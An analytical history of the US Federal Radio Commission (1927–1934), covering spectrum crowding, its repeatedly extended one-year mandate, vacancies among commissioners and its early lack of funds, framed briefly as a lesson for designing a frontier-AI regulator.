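# The Federal Radio Commission, 1927 to 1934: a temporary regulator short of money and staff

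## Radio regulation before 1927 and the creation of the commission

The Federal Radio Commission was a five-member body of the US government that licensed radio stations from March 1927 to July 1934. Congress created it in a hurry after the Commerce Department lost the legal power to tell stations which frequencies to use, and expected it to finish most of its work in a year, but it lasted seven. Congress at first gave it no money of its own, and it relied on engineers and lawyers lent by other parts of the government. Anyone designing a regulator for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) faces some of the same questions, such as how long the mandate should last and where a body with no staff can find experts.

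Most of the commission's troubles went back to a shortage of room on the dial, so the physics comes first.

### Why 732 stations did not fit

A radio station sends out a steady wave at one frequency, the carrier, and adding speech or music makes the signal occupy frequencies on both sides of it. In *Engineering Aspects of the Work of the Federal Radio Commission* (1929), J. H. Dellinger, a government physicist and the commission's former chief engineer, set out how wide a band of frequencies each kind of signal needs. Telegraph dots and dashes take a few tenths of a kilocycle (a thousand cycles per second, now called a kilohertz). Speech and music take about 10 kilocycles, and television of fair quality would have taken 100.

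Broadcasting frequencies, or channels, were 10 kilocycles apart. The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, which makes 96 channels counting both ends. Six of these belonged to Canada under an informal understanding, which left 90, the figure the Federal Radio Commission (1928) used in its second annual report. In its first, the Commission (1927) had described the problem as placing 732 stations on 89 wavelengths.

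The government could have made more channels by spacing them more closely or widening the broadcast band. Engineers and manufacturers opposed both at public hearings in the spring of 1927, and the Federal Radio Commission agreed with them. A wider band would have inconvenienced listeners, and by 1928 the frequencies above and below it had filled up too. The commission called even 10-kilocycle spacing a compromise with good reception.

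When waves of slightly different frequency from two stations reach the same receiver, they produce a whistle whose pitch is the difference between the two frequencies, an effect engineers call heterodyne interference. Stations exactly 10 kilocycles apart produce a tone of 10,000 cycles, which most receivers of the 1920s barely reproduced and most people have trouble hearing. At a separation of 8, 7 or 6 kilocycles, the tone is low enough to be clearly audible.

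Stations that shared a channel suffered worse interference. They were supposed to transmit on the same frequency, but their transmitters drifted. A commission rule of April 1927 let each station stray by half a kilocycle, so two of them could end up as much as 1,000 cycles apart. The consulting engineer John V. L. Hogan pointed out in *A Study of Heterodyne Interference* (1929) that a difference of 500 cycles produces a note about an octave above middle C, in the range where radio sets responded best.

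The whistle also travels much further than the programme. Hogan's rule for the strength of a signal on an average night was

E = 2.9 × √P / d

where E is the field strength in millivolts per metre, P the radiated power in watts and d the distance in miles. For a listener somewhere between two equally powerful stations the power cancels out, and only the ratio of the two distances matters. Hogan thought the wanted signal had to be 100 times as strong as the other to keep the second programme from being heard, and as much as 500 times as strong to get rid of the whistle. Now put two 5,000-watt stations on one channel at opposite ends of the country, 3,000 miles apart. A listener 200 miles from the nearer one receives it only about 14 times as strongly as the other, and hears a very bad whistle with a second programme underneath. Taken literally, the 500-to-1 test leaves each station a clean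 circle about six miles in radius.

That overstates the problem for small stations, because static drowns out a faint whistle, and 50-watt stations could share a channel at much shorter distances. The calculation holds for large stations. By Dellinger's working figures, a 5,000-watt station's programme carried about 100 miles under good conditions, while the whistle from two such stations carried 3,000 miles, so no two stations of that size could share a channel anywhere in the United States. Stations of 1,000 watts could share one if they were at least 1,800 miles apart. The remedy was to hold every transmitter so exactly on frequency that the whistle fell below the range of hearing, but in 1929 engineers had managed this only in isolated cases.

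Interference between stations was mainly a night-time problem. By day, the D layer of the upper atmosphere absorbs signals in the broadcast band, so a station reaches only as far as the wave that travels along the ground. After sunset, according to NOAA's *Fast Facts*, the D layer disappears, and signals bounce off the higher ionosphere and come down far away. The FCC still makes most AM stations reduce their power or shut down at night for this reason. Audiences were also largest between sundown and midnight, from September to March, as the appeals court observed in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*. Night-time signals were erratic as well. In *Some Principles of Broadcast Frequency Allocation* (1929), L. E. Whittemore of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company considered two stations 500 miles apart on one channel and found that the area either could serve might vary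 from a circle five miles across to one 200 miles across.

Whittemore calculated that 90 stations could operate at once with one on each channel, or 360 with four on each, which he thought practicable if transmitters held their frequencies closely enough. Choosing a number between these limits meant choosing whom to serve, because only a station alone on its channel could reach distant farms, while stations that shared a channel served the towns around them. Keeping 50 channels for single stations and putting four stations on each of the other 40 would allow 210 stations.

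The 732 stations of 1927 averaged about eight to a channel. Some shared time, so they were never all on the air at once, but there were still far too many. The Federal Radio Commission said in 1927 that no plan could end interference without removing at least 400 stations, which would have left about 330, not far below Whittemore's upper limit. Stations in the same city also had to be 50 kilocycles apart for ordinary receivers to separate them. At that spacing the whole band could hold only 20 stations, but New York and Chicago together had more than 100.

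### The breakdown of 1926

Until 1926 the Commerce Department kept some order in radio with very little legal authority. The Radio Act of 1912 dealt mainly with ships and required every transmitter to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. When broadcasting arrived in the early 1920s, the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, also assigned frequencies and hours, and most stations complied, but the Zenith Radio Corporation did not. Its Chicago station, WJAZ, was assigned two hours a week, and in January 1926 it moved to one of the Canadian channels and broadcast for longer. The government sued and lost. A federal judge ruled in April that the 1912 Act gave the Secretary no power to limit the number of licences or fix frequencies, and in July the Acting Attorney General agreed. Stations could now choose their own frequencies. About 250 new ones came on the air before the new law passed, and some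 older ones raised their power fivefold or tenfold. By the time the commission took over, 41 American stations were on the Canadian channels or overlapping them, and 129 were between the regular channels, where each spoiled reception on three wavelengths, its own and the nearest one on either side.

Orestes Caldwell, one of the first commissioners, called this anarchy in a speech that the Federal Radio Commission reprinted in its first report. He was defending a new agency and had reason to exaggerate. By the commission's count, fewer than one station in five had left the regular scale of frequencies, so most broadcasters had shown some restraint. But the whistle caused by interfering signals carried so far that a few stations could spoil reception over a wide area.

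Besides its concern for listeners, Congress worried that stations might gain property rights in the airwaves. Stations had begun to take their disputes to court, and judges were siding with whoever had used a frequency first. On 8 December 1926, Congress passed a stopgap joint resolution, whose text appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47.—Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. It limited broadcasting licences to 90 days and required every applicant to waive any claim to a wavelength based on past use. The resolution protected the government's position but didn't give anyone the power to move a station.

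### The bargain in the Radio Act of 1927

Almost everyone agreed that someone should have that power, but they disagreed about who. In March 1926 the House passed a bill by Representative Wallace White of Maine that gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. Opponents said this would make one politician a "radio czar". In July the Senate passed a version by Clarence Dill of Washington that set up an independent commission. Negotiators from the two chambers worked out a compromise that winter, and President Calvin Coolidge signed it on 23 February 1927.

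The *United States Radio Act of 1927* gave the commission the licensing powers for one year from its first meeting. After that, all of them except the power to revoke licences would pass to the Secretary, and the commission would become something like a part-time court. It would decide applications that someone disputed or that the applicant asked it to decide, and it would hear appeals against the Secretary's rulings as new cases. Each commissioner would earn $10,000 in the first year, then $30 for each day of work.

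Under the compromise, the commission favored by the Senate would carry out the first large-scale sorting of stations, arguably the most important task, and the Secretary of Commerce, favored by the House, would then handle the routine work. Neither side had changed its view of who should regulate radio in the long run.

The Act also divided the work between the commission and the Commerce Department from the start. The department continued to receive applications, inspect transmitters, examine operators and assign call letters, mostly through its Radio Division. The commission could make rules about frequencies, but it depended on the department's inspectors to find out whether stations obeyed them.

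On paper its own powers were broad. Congress authorised it to:

- grant, renew, refuse and revoke licences;
- sort stations into classes and prescribe the service each class should give;
- assign every station its frequency, power and hours, and change them without the owner's consent if the public interest called for it;
- decide where stations could stand and what area each should serve;
- regulate transmitting equipment and make rules to prevent interference;
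- make special rules for chain broadcasting (what people now call networks) and require stations to keep records of their programmes;
- hold hearings, summon witnesses and demand documents.

The Act barred the commission from censoring programmes and from issuing broadcasting licences for more than three years. A licence gave its holder no ownership of the channel, and applicants again had to waive any claim from earlier use. The commission noted in its first report that the Act also made no provision for buying stations out or condemning them with compensation. To reduce the number of stations, it had to persuade owners to merge or give up, or else refuse them a licence and defend the refusal.

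Congress supplied a single test for that decision, "public interest, convenience, or necessity". It took the phrase from the regulation of utilities such as streetcar lines and gas companies, and did not define it.

The President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Congress had divided the country into five zones, and each commissioner had to live in a different one. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could have a financial interest in making or selling radio equipment or in running stations. The first five were to serve staggered terms of two to six years, although the commission was due to lose most of its work after one year.

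The zones had roughly equal populations, with one large exception. The Federal Radio Commission gave the figures below in 1928.

| Zone | States and territories | Population (millions) | Area (thousand square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | New England, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Virgin Islands | 27.4 | 129 |
| Second | Pennsylvania, Virginia, West Virginia, Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky | 28.1 | 248 |
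| Third | The South, from North Carolina and Florida west to Texas and Oklahoma | 28.1 | 762 |
| Fourth | The Midwest, from Indiana west to Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas | 26.8 | 658 |
| Fifth | The Mountain and Pacific states, Hawaii, Alaska | 11.3 | 1,774 |

In the original Act, the zones determined little more than who sat on the commission. The standard for distributing stations was "fair, efficient, and equitable radio service" to the different states and communities. Congress tightened it in 1928 with the Davis Amendment, which required equal broadcasting facilities for each zone and divided each zone's share among its states by population.

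The handover to the Secretary never took place. Congress postponed it twice and then left the powers with the commission "until otherwise provided for by law", according to the U.S. Code. The commission kept them until 1934, when the Federal Communications Commission replaced it. The new commission had even broader powers over commercial broadcasters, according to *February 1927*, by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences.

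| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February 1927 | Coolidge signs the Radio Act |
| 15 March 1927 | The commission meets for the first time and its one year begins |
| 24 April 1927 | Penalties for broadcasting without a licence take effect |
| 15 June 1927 | New assignments for nearly all stations take effect |
| 28 March 1928 | The first extension and the Davis Amendment become law |
| 11 November 1928 | A second nationwide reallocation takes effect |
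| 4 March 1929 | The second extension becomes law |
| 18 December 1929 | Congress removes the sunset date, on which the powers would have passed to the Secretary |
| 1932 | The Radio Division moves from the Commerce Department into the commission |
| July 1934 | The Federal Communications Commission takes over |

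## The one-year mandate and its extensions

The commission's one-year mandate began with its first meeting, on 15 March 1927, so its licensing powers were due to pass to the Secretary of Commerce on 16 March 1928.

The commissioners' first nationwide reallocation took effect only in mid-June, which left them nine months of their one-year mandate to find out whether it worked. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell explained in a speech printed in the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1927) that signals travelled so unevenly in different directions that only experience could settle where each station fitted. He expected the trial to last through the winter, when signals carried furthest, so it would have ended at about the same time as the commission's powers.

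The commission had time for one attempt to end interference, and it did not succeed. The commission wrote in its *Second Annual Report* (1928) that the June plan had reduced interference in the big cities, but that stations sharing a channel were still ruining reception in the countryside. The Museum of Broadcast Communications, in *Federal Radio Commission*, calls Congress naive for expecting one year to be enough.

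### The handover that Congress planned

Under section 5 of the Act, the Secretary would have begun issuing licences in March 1928, leaving the commission mainly with disputed applications and appeals. Congress gave interested parties 10 days to protest against an application and 30 days to appeal against a ruling, and it let the Secretary refer any other question to the commission.

Protests would have been common because every channel was full, so a better assignment for one station usually meant a worse one for another. The commission held 51 hearings on requests for better assignments between July 1927 and March 1928, and in the great majority at least one other station opposed the change. Louis G. Caldwell, the commission's former general counsel (not Commissioner Orestes Caldwell), argued in *Three Years of Federal Radio Commission* (1930) that nearly every controversial matter would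 have reached the commission almost automatically. He also pointed out that no bill pending in the years just before 1927 would have left regulation to the Secretary alone. If he was right, the handover would mainly have changed who dealt with uncontested cases, and the appeals body would have been busy for much of the year.

Congress wrote the pay clause on the assumption that the commission's one-year mandate would not be extended. Commissioners were to receive $10,000 for the first year and $30 a day after that, so a commissioner would have needed about 333 paid days to match his first-year salary. A radio engineer could hardly have made up the difference in his own industry, because the ban on financial interests in radio would have stayed in force. Congress extended the salary each time it extended the commission's powers, so the daily rate never came into use.

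### Three extensions

Congress missed its first deadline for extending the commission's powers. On 5 March 1928, eleven days before the powers were due to pass to the Secretary, the House Rules Committee proposed bringing the extension to the floor in a one-page report by Snell, *Continue powers and authority of Federal Radio Commission 1 year* (1928). The negotiators for the two chambers filed their report, White's *Continuing powers and authority of Federal Radio Commission* (1928), on 19 March, after the deadline. The bill became law on 28 March. On a literal reading of the 1927 Act, the Secretary had held the licensing powers for the previous twelve days. *An Act Continuing for one year the powers and authority* (1928) addressed the gap by providing that the powers "shall continue to be vested" in the commission and that "one year" in the old law now meant two. The broadcasting licences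 in force ran to 1 April, so no station lost its licence in the meantime.

*Radio Laws of the U.S.* (1931) compiles the texts of the later Acts. Each of the first two extensions moved several dates, and those dates did not coincide.

| Act became law | Commission's powers last until | Salaries last until | Commissioners' terms end | Maximum broadcasting licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 1927 | One year after first meeting | One year after first meeting | 1929 to 1933, one each year | Three years |
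| 28 March 1928 | 16 March 1929 | 16 March 1929 | All on 23 February 1929 | Three months, until 1 January 1930 |
| 4 March 1929 | 31 December 1929 | 16 March 1930 | All on 23 February 1930 | Three months, until 1 January 1931 |
| 18 December 1929 | Until Congress provides otherwise | Until Congress provides otherwise | No change | No change |

The 1928 Act, which also contained the quota provision for the zones, shortened the terms of four of the five seats. All five terms now ended three weeks before the commission's powers did, so the Senate could reconsider the whole membership at about the time Congress decided whether to keep the commission. Variety (1939) attributed the shortened terms to anger in Congress at the commission's failure to meet lawmakers' "highly conflicting expectations".

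A year later both chambers held hearings on bills to extend the commission's powers to 16 March 1930. Congress settled on 31 December 1929 but let the commissioners' salaries run to March, perhaps because nobody changed the date in the original bill. If the powers had lapsed on schedule, five commissioners would have sat as an appeals body on full pay for almost eleven weeks. The 1929 Act again ended every term early. It also let the commission hire a general counsel at $10,000 a year, the same as a commissioner, and up to three assistant counsel at $7,500.

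Congress may have put off a permanent decision because a larger agency might soon replace the commission. Bills to bring telegraph, telephone and radio regulation together in one agency had been before Congress since January 1928, according to *Federal Radio Legislation* (1929) by Frederic P. Lee, the Senate's legislative counsel.

The third extension passed quickly. Clarence Dill, whose Senate bill of 1926 had proposed an independent commission, submitted the committee report, *Federal Radio Commission* (1929), on 11 December 1929, and the bill became law a week later, 13 days before the deadline. The three-section Act kept the handover clause but extended its "one year" until the law should provide otherwise. It did the same for the salaries and authorised a chief engineer on $10,000 with two assistants. All five commissioners' terms still ended in February 1930 under the previous Act,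 but they then received new terms of two to six years. The Federal Radio Commission's *Fifth Annual Report* (1931) lists the same five members with the same expiry dates.

### Licences for sixty days at a time

The commission, which Congress was renewing about once a year, was itself renewing broadcasters' licences every few weeks. The licences that took effect on 15 June 1927 lasted 60 days. The commission renewed them for another 60, extended them to the end of October by a general order (a numbered rule covering many stations at once), and issued new ones that ran to the end of December. Ten more general orders then extended those, mostly by a month at a time, to 11 November 1928. The licences reached 13 expiry dates in 17 months, about one every 40 days, and no renewal or extension added much more than two months.

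Most of the evidence suggests that the commission issued short licences for reasons other than its own short life. The 1927 Act allowed three-year licences and did not prevent the commission from issuing licences that would outlast its powers. The Secretary of Commerce had already limited broadcasters to 90 days under the 1912 Act, as Lee records, although the Attorney General thought the Secretary had no authority to do so. The commission said in 1927 that it wanted to test the new assignments before fixing them.

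From March 1928 the commission could no longer license broadcasting stations for more than three months at a time. Congress applied this cap to "the licensing authority" and set it to last nine months longer than the commission's powers, so it would also have bound the Secretary of Commerce if he had taken over licensing. The cap probably had the same purpose as the 90-day limit of December 1926, which was to keep stations from acquiring rights in their channels. Other kinds of station could be licensed for up to a year, but the commission kept experimental stations on three-month licences until May 1929.

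Short licences gave the commission leverage over stations. It could revoke a licence or refuse to renew it, but it could not suspend one for a minor offence, and in its *Fourth Annual Report* (1930) it asked Congress for that power. Revocation was slow, because a station had 30 days' notice and could put the order on hold by asking for a hearing. A licence close to expiry gave the commission an early chance to question the station. The commission told every station to file a renewal application by 15 January 1928, on a longer form with questions about network connections, advertising and programmes, and it used these applications as the basis for its attempt that summer to remove stations from the air.

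Three-month licences also created a lot of paperwork. The commission could not delegate even routine licensing to its staff, so it had to make a formal finding and enter it in the minutes for every licence and renewal, as Louis Caldwell complained in Radio Broadcast. With just under 700 broadcasting stations in mid-1928, renewing each one separately every three months would have meant about 2,800 findings a year, not counting ships, aircraft and amateurs. This helps explain the blanket extensions.

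The cap on licence length remained in place for a year after the deadline. *Federal Radio Commission*, an item in the New Zealand press, reports that critics of the fourth annual report were still complaining that the commission had ignored broadcasters' demand for yearly licences instead of three-month ones.

### What the deadline did, and what it did not

In 1930 the commission wrote that its temporary existence had "naturally imposed certain restrictions" on hiring, planning and other work, but it gave no examples. Louis Caldwell wrote in Radio Broadcast that engineers and lawyers could now take a job without fear that it would disappear within a year, when regulation went back to the Commerce Department. The commission had hired Caldwell himself as general counsel in June 1928, and J. H. Dellinger as chief engineer that August, both for only a limited period.

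Lack of money hurt the commission before the one-year mandate did. The commission opened with a handful of clerks in rooms borrowed from the Commerce Department because it had no appropriation, and a permanent charter would not have changed that.

By 1929 money was no longer the main constraint, and the deadline had not stopped the commission from growing. According to its *Third Annual Report* (1929), the staff rose from 31 to 90 between July 1928 and July 1929, even though the commission was still due to lose most of its powers within months. The legal division grew from 3 people to 16 and the engineering division from 5 to 16. The commission still left about $80,000 of its $355,000 unspent that year. The deadline probably limited who would come, and for how long, more than it limited the number of staff.

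The commission's temporary status and its shortage of money were sometimes linked. In February 1930, six weeks after removing the sunset date, Congress had to vote another $31,000 for the current year and release $75,000 left over from earlier years. It backdated both to the day the commission became permanent. Presumably Congress had budgeted for a body that would soon shrink.

It is harder to judge how the short mandate affected planning. After almost three years, the commission's only rules were general orders that Louis Caldwell called "a rather heterogeneous lot," and it had no standard for how far apart stations of a given power should be if they shared a channel. Within about six months of becoming permanent, it had adopted a code of practice for hearings and provided for examiners to conduct them, which the 1927 Act had allowed all along. It also set up a division to index the files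 that had piled up since 1927. The timing suggests that permanence helped. But the commission said the delay over hearings arose because radio law was too new to have precedents, and it had not felt justified in handing hearings to subordinates until it had a settled procedure.

The commission also allocated the high frequencies used for telegraphy, ships and aircraft. It had the same deadline and budget for this work, and applicants asked for many times more frequencies than there were. Louis Caldwell wrote in an article that he found almost no criticism of the engineering there, while in broadcasting the commission fell short in exactly the matters on which members of Congress had been most vocal. They mostly left the high-frequency work alone. The two cases differ in other ways, since the Navy lent the commission experts for the high-frequency work and fewer listeners cared about the outcome.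 Caldwell was also defending an institution he had served. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame the weak broadcasting decisions on the deadline alone, though the deadline did bring the commissioners back to Congress every winter to ask for their jobs.

### The case for a short mandate

The most obvious advantage of the short mandate was control by Congress, and Congress used it. The House hearings, published as *Federal Radio Commission* (1929), ran from 8 January to 4 February 1929. The Senate's, published as *Continuing Federal Radio Commission to Mar. 16, 1930* (1929), ran from 8 January to 8 February. One of the committees examined the commission's award of 40 high-frequency channels to a single firm, the Universal Wireless Communication Company. *A Well-Balanced Federal Radio Commission* (1929), in the magazine Radio Broadcast, reported that the testimony suggested the commission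 had gathered little evidence that the company could make good use of the channels.

The yearly extensions took up the commissioners' time and took away some of their independence. Louis Caldwell described the annual sessions as "gruelling inquisitions" into the members' conduct and opinions, and complained of constant pressure from senators and congressmen over individual cases. Radio Broadcast argued that the high-frequency questions were far too complex for a brief look once a year. Even if the commission's mandate had had no expiry date, Congress could have called the commissioners in, since it approved their funding and the Senate confirmed them.

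At the 1929 hearings, Commissioner Orestes Caldwell, whose resignation took effect on 23 February, argued against regulating radio by commission. His colleagues wanted the commission to keep its powers because so many of its problems were still unsolved. Broadcasters in general did not mind whether the commission or the Commerce Department regulated them. Henry Bellows, a former commissioner who spoke for their trade association, testified that the association wanted any further reallocation to be gradual.

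Self-interest may have influenced both sides, since Caldwell was leaving and his colleagues stood to lose their salaries and most of their authority, but Caldwell also had a respectable argument. Radio Broadcast thought he understood allocation as a national engineering problem better than any other member, past or present. Even Louis Caldwell, who favoured a commission, agreed that a single official would handle routine licences more efficiently. The other commissioners' argument was weaker than it sounded. They wanted more time because they had not finished the job on schedule, but any temporary body can give that reason, and it sounds more convincing when the body has achieved less.

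A second argument for a short mandate is that it forces the legislature to review the law and correct it. The commission's short mandate had little such effect. Informed people largely agreed about the defects of the 1927 Act, according to Louis Caldwell, and one of the plainest was the rule that the commissioners had to approve every routine licence themselves. Congress renewed the commission three times without changing that rule. Another defect, recognised for some time, was that the court hearing appeals could take new evidence and substitute its own decision for the commission's. Congress limited the court to questions of law in July 1930, when it no longer faced a renewal deadline.

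The renewals brought some useful changes, above all new posts for lawyers and engineers. But because the renewal bills had to pass by a deadline, members of Congress could easily attach other measures to them. In 1928 they added the quota provision, which Louis Caldwell considered unscientific and a hindrance to the commission's work.

The deadline did little to restrain the commission's growth. People who feared a permanent bureaucracy could hope that it would keep the commission small, or even let it fade into an occasional court of appeal, but Congress never let that happen. The staff almost tripled in the last full year before the commission became permanent, and it grew from 90 to 132 in the two years from July 1929. The first increase was partly catching up after a year without money, so the figures don't prove that deadlines make agencies grow.

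## Empty seats, budget and staff

Four of the five men President Calvin Coolidge chose as commissioners in March 1927 knew radio well. Rear Admiral W. H. G. Bullard, the chairman, had directed the Navy's communications. John Dillon had inspected stations for the Commerce Department, Henry Bellows had managed the station WCCO in Minneapolis, and Orestes Caldwell was an engineer who edited trade magazines. The fifth, Eugene Sykes, was a former judge of the Mississippi Supreme Court. According to a profile in the magazine Broadcasting, Sykes told Coolidge that he was "just a lawyer" and knew nothing about radio, and Coolidge replied that Sykes's job was to keep the commission within the law. Three of the four experts were gone by the end of November 1927, and Caldwell left in February 1929. Sykes served until the commission closed in 1934.

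### The Senate's delay

The Senate confirmed Bullard, Dillon and Sykes before its session ended on 4 March 1927, but not Bellows or Caldwell. It had little time, because Coolidge's choices became known only on 2 March, during a filibuster. According to Flannery (1995), in *Commissioners of the FCC, 1927-1994*, some senators also feared that Dillon, Bellows and Caldwell were too much under the control of Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, and complained that Caldwell favoured the Radio Corporation of America, the company behind the NBC network.

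The Senate had wanted to keep licensing out of Hoover's hands, so ties to him were bound to count against a nominee. But those ties can't fully explain the Senate's decisions, because it confirmed Dillon, who had worked for Hoover's department. One entry in Flannery's book lists all three men as confirmed on 3 March 1927, but the Federal Radio Commission's second annual report, which is the better source, gives 30 March 1928 for Caldwell.

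The Constitution lets the President fill vacancies during a Senate recess, with appointments that last until the end of the Senate's next session. Bellows and Caldwell could sit and vote like the other three, but they could not draw a salary. An Act of 1863 barred the Treasury from paying a recess appointee before the Senate confirmed him if his seat had been vacant while the Senate was in session. The rule applied to both men because Congress had created the seats nine days before it adjourned.

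Dillon fell ill in June 1927, the month the first nationwide assignments took effect, and died on 8 October. Bellows resigned on 31 October after seven and a half months, perhaps partly because he had not been paid. Bullard, who had been lobbying the House Appropriations Committee for money, died of a heart attack on 24 November.

Coolidge filled two of the seats quickly. Sam Pickard, the commission's secretary, replaced Bellows the next day. He had run farm broadcasts for the Department of Agriculture. Harold Lafount, a civil engineer who had managed land and water companies in Utah, took Dillon's seat on 14 November. Bullard's seat stayed empty for four months before going to Ira Robinson, a former chief justice of West Virginia's highest court. Flannery repeats a rumour that Coolidge asked between 20 and 30 people before Robinson accepted. Robinson's only radio experience was picking up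 distant stations on his set at home. His colleagues elected him chairman a week after his appointment.

From Bullard's death until 30 March 1928, Sykes was the only confirmed member. While Congress was deciding whether to extend the commission's powers and how to divide stations among the zones, Caldwell, Pickard and Lafount needed Senate approval to keep their jobs. The Senate confirmed all three, along with Robinson, two days after the extension became law, with Caldwell approved by 36 votes to 35. Senators may have been waiting to see whether the commission would keep its licensing powers.

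The four gained little security from it, because the new law ended every term the following February. Caldwell told engineering students at Purdue University a month later that radio had become "the football of politicians". He also told an interviewer that the commissioners had "made such a mess of it" in the first year that his conscience would not let him quit.

### Twelve men in five seats

Ten men had held the commission's five seats by March 1930, as Louis Caldwell, its former general counsel, pointed out. Two more joined before it closed.

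| Zone | Commissioners | Time the seat was empty |
|---|---|---|
| First | Orestes Caldwell (March 1927 to February 1929), William Starbuck (from May 1929) | 68 days in 1929 |
| Second | W. H. G. Bullard (March to November 1927), Ira Robinson (March 1928 to January 1932), Thad Brown (from spring 1932) | 126 days in 1927–28, about ten weeks in 1932 |
| Third | Eugene Sykes (from March 1927) | 25 days between terms in 1933 |
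| Fourth | Henry Bellows (March to October 1927), Sam Pickard (November 1927 to January 1929), Charles Saltzman (May 1929 to July 1932), James Hanley (from April 1933) | 91 days in 1929, 256 days in 1932–33 |
| Fifth | John Dillon (March to October 1927), Harold Lafount (from November 1927) | 37 days in 1927 |

Louis Caldwell also wrote that for considerable periods the commission had three members "and even less". But the dates in the commission's reports show that at least three men always held office during its first three years. Caldwell may have counted only confirmed members, or he may have left out absent ones, such as Bullard, who was still on his way back from China when the commission first met.

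The worst gap of those years came in early 1929. Pickard resigned on 31 January and Orestes Caldwell on 23 February, leaving only three members until 2 May, according to the commission's third annual report (Federal Radio Commission, 1929). Those three were still correcting mistakes in the nationwide reallocation of the previous November. Arthur Batcheller, a government radio supervisor, was the first nominee for Caldwell's seat, according to Radio Broadcast, but the seat went to Starbuck, an engineer and patent lawyer. Saltzman, the other new member, was a retired general who had led the Army's Signal Corps.

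Several senior employees left too. Three men served as general counsel within eighteen months, and the second, Bethuel Webster, resigned three days before Congress made the commission permanent.

Seats still fell vacant after the commission became permanent. When Robinson resigned in January 1932, President Hoover nominated Thad Brown, the general counsel, who had worked for Hoover's election in 1928. Senator James Couzens, who chaired the committee handling the nomination, called it political and accused Brown of misconduct in an earlier post as Ohio's secretary of state. Brown took office about ten weeks later. The longest vacancy began that July, when Saltzman resigned, and lasted through a presidential election and a change of government. Hoover had nominated J. C. Jensen for the seat, but President Franklin Roosevelt gave it to James Hanley, a Nebraska lawyer who had organised Roosevelt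 clubs. Hanley told senators he had no experience of radio.

The short mandate can explain why all the terms ended at once in 1929 and 1930, but an eight-month vacancy in 1932 came from party politics. Such a vacancy could have happened under any charter that required a presidential nomination and a Senate vote.

### Where the commissioners went

All three commissioners who resigned before 1930 went back to the radio business or its trade press. Bellows joined the board of the National Association of Broadcasters in 1928, managed a broadcasting company from 1929 and became a vice-president of the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) in 1930. Pickard left to become a vice-president of CBS. Orestes Caldwell returned to the publisher McGraw-Hill.

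The ban on financial interests in radio applied only to serving commissioners. In 1934 Lafount took charge of the watch company Bulova's radio interests, and in 1935 Hanley opened a radio law practice in Washington. Sykes became the first chairman of the Federal Communications Commission.

Pickard's later career ended in scandal. He had acquired 240 shares in WOKO, a station in Albany, New York, after promising to help it join the CBS network and to supply engineers free of charge. He concealed the shares for 12 years. The Federal Communications Commission refused to renew the station's licence, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1946. Pickard made the bargain as a network executive, so it is little evidence of how he voted as a commissioner.

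These moves are weak evidence of bias, because Bellows and Orestes Caldwell had come from the industry. In 1927, most people who knew enough about radio to be useful had learned about it in a company, in the armed forces or in the government's radio offices. The commissioners who came from companies had jobs to return to and little reason to stay in a post that Congress might abolish within a year.

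### Why Congress voted no money

*Broadcasting* wrote in 1932 that Congress had forgotten the commission in its appropriations, but the executive branch had asked for money. On 26 February 1927, three days after the Radio Act became law, the Budget Bureau requested enough to last until June 1928 in the two-page *Federal Radio Commission, supplemental estimate of appropriation for Federal Radio Commission* (1927).

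Congress had six days left, and the Senate spent much of that time on a filibuster. According to the United Press Association's *The Filibuster*, senators were sleeping in their seats on 3 March. The filibuster was over whether to seat William Vare, whose election to the Senate was in dispute, but it held up the spending bills, including a $38 million deficiency bill (one that adds money to an existing budget).

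A request made so late would normally have gone into a deficiency bill, so the commission probably lost its money in the filibuster. The United Press dispatch does not mention the commission or suggest that Congress meant to deny it money. Still, the risk was foreseeable. Macmahon observed in *Second Session of the Sixty-Ninth Congress* that filibusters were the rule at the end of a short session. Congress had created the agency in the last days of such a session without putting any money in the law, and it did not meet again until December.

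Hoover's department, which was already lending the commission rooms, made up part of the difference. It allotted $50,000 from its own budget for enforcing the radio laws, to cover July 1927 to January 1928. The commission was meant to be independent of the Secretary, but it depended on him for its offices and budget for most of its first year.

Louis Caldwell was nearly right when he wrote that the commission had no appropriation in its first year. Congress first voted it money in a deficiency act for fiscal 1928 (the year to June 1928), which added $52,186, apparently for the remaining five months. The commission's monthly budget rose from about $7,100 to about $10,400.

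| Fiscal 1928 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Allotment from the Commerce Department | $50,000 |
| Deficiency act | $52,186 |
| **Total available** | **$102,186** |
| Salaries | $83,977 |
| Travel | $5,105 |
| Supplies | $2,021 |
| Telephone, telegraph and postage | $744 |
| Printing and binding | $698 |
| **Total spent** | **$92,545** |

A full commission's salaries would have taken about $29,000 of the first $50,000. The deaths and the unpaid seats left more for clerks, but not enough for the commission to hire engineers or lawyers of its own. It ended the year with almost $10,000 unspent, presumably because so much of the money came late.

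The commissioners did much of the office work that a staff would normally do. In the early days they did their own clerical work, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, and Bellows held press conferences twice a week. In April 1928 they formally divided the duties. Lafount took the budget, office employees and routine licensing, Pickard took press relations and broadcasting methods, and Robinson took legal matters and the design of forms. In July 1928 the commission had 31 people, including the five commissioners and their five secretaries.

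### More money, and where the work came from

The commission's finances improved quickly from July 1928. The figures below come from its annual reports, including Federal Radio Commission (1930), Federal Radio Commission (1931), Federal Radio Commission (1932) and Federal Radio Commission (1933). The conversion to today's dollars uses consumer prices and is rough, especially for the last two years, when prices had fallen sharply. The application counts exclude applications from amateurs and from people seeking operators' licences.

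| Fiscal year to June | Money available | Today's dollars | Spent | Staff at end of year | Applications | Applications per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | $102,186 | $2 million | $92,545 | 31 (57 by September) | – | – |
| 1929 | $355,183 | $7 million | $275,345 | 90 | 6,927 | 77 |
| 1930 | $295,440 | $6 million | $291,984 | – | 8,543 | – |
| 1931 | $450,000 | $9 million | $444,180 | 132 | 10,030 | 76 |
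| 1932 | $465,380 | $11 million | $454,198 | 124 | 8,034 | 65 |
| 1933 | $872,000 | $22 million | $824,572 | 237 | 8,061 | 34 |

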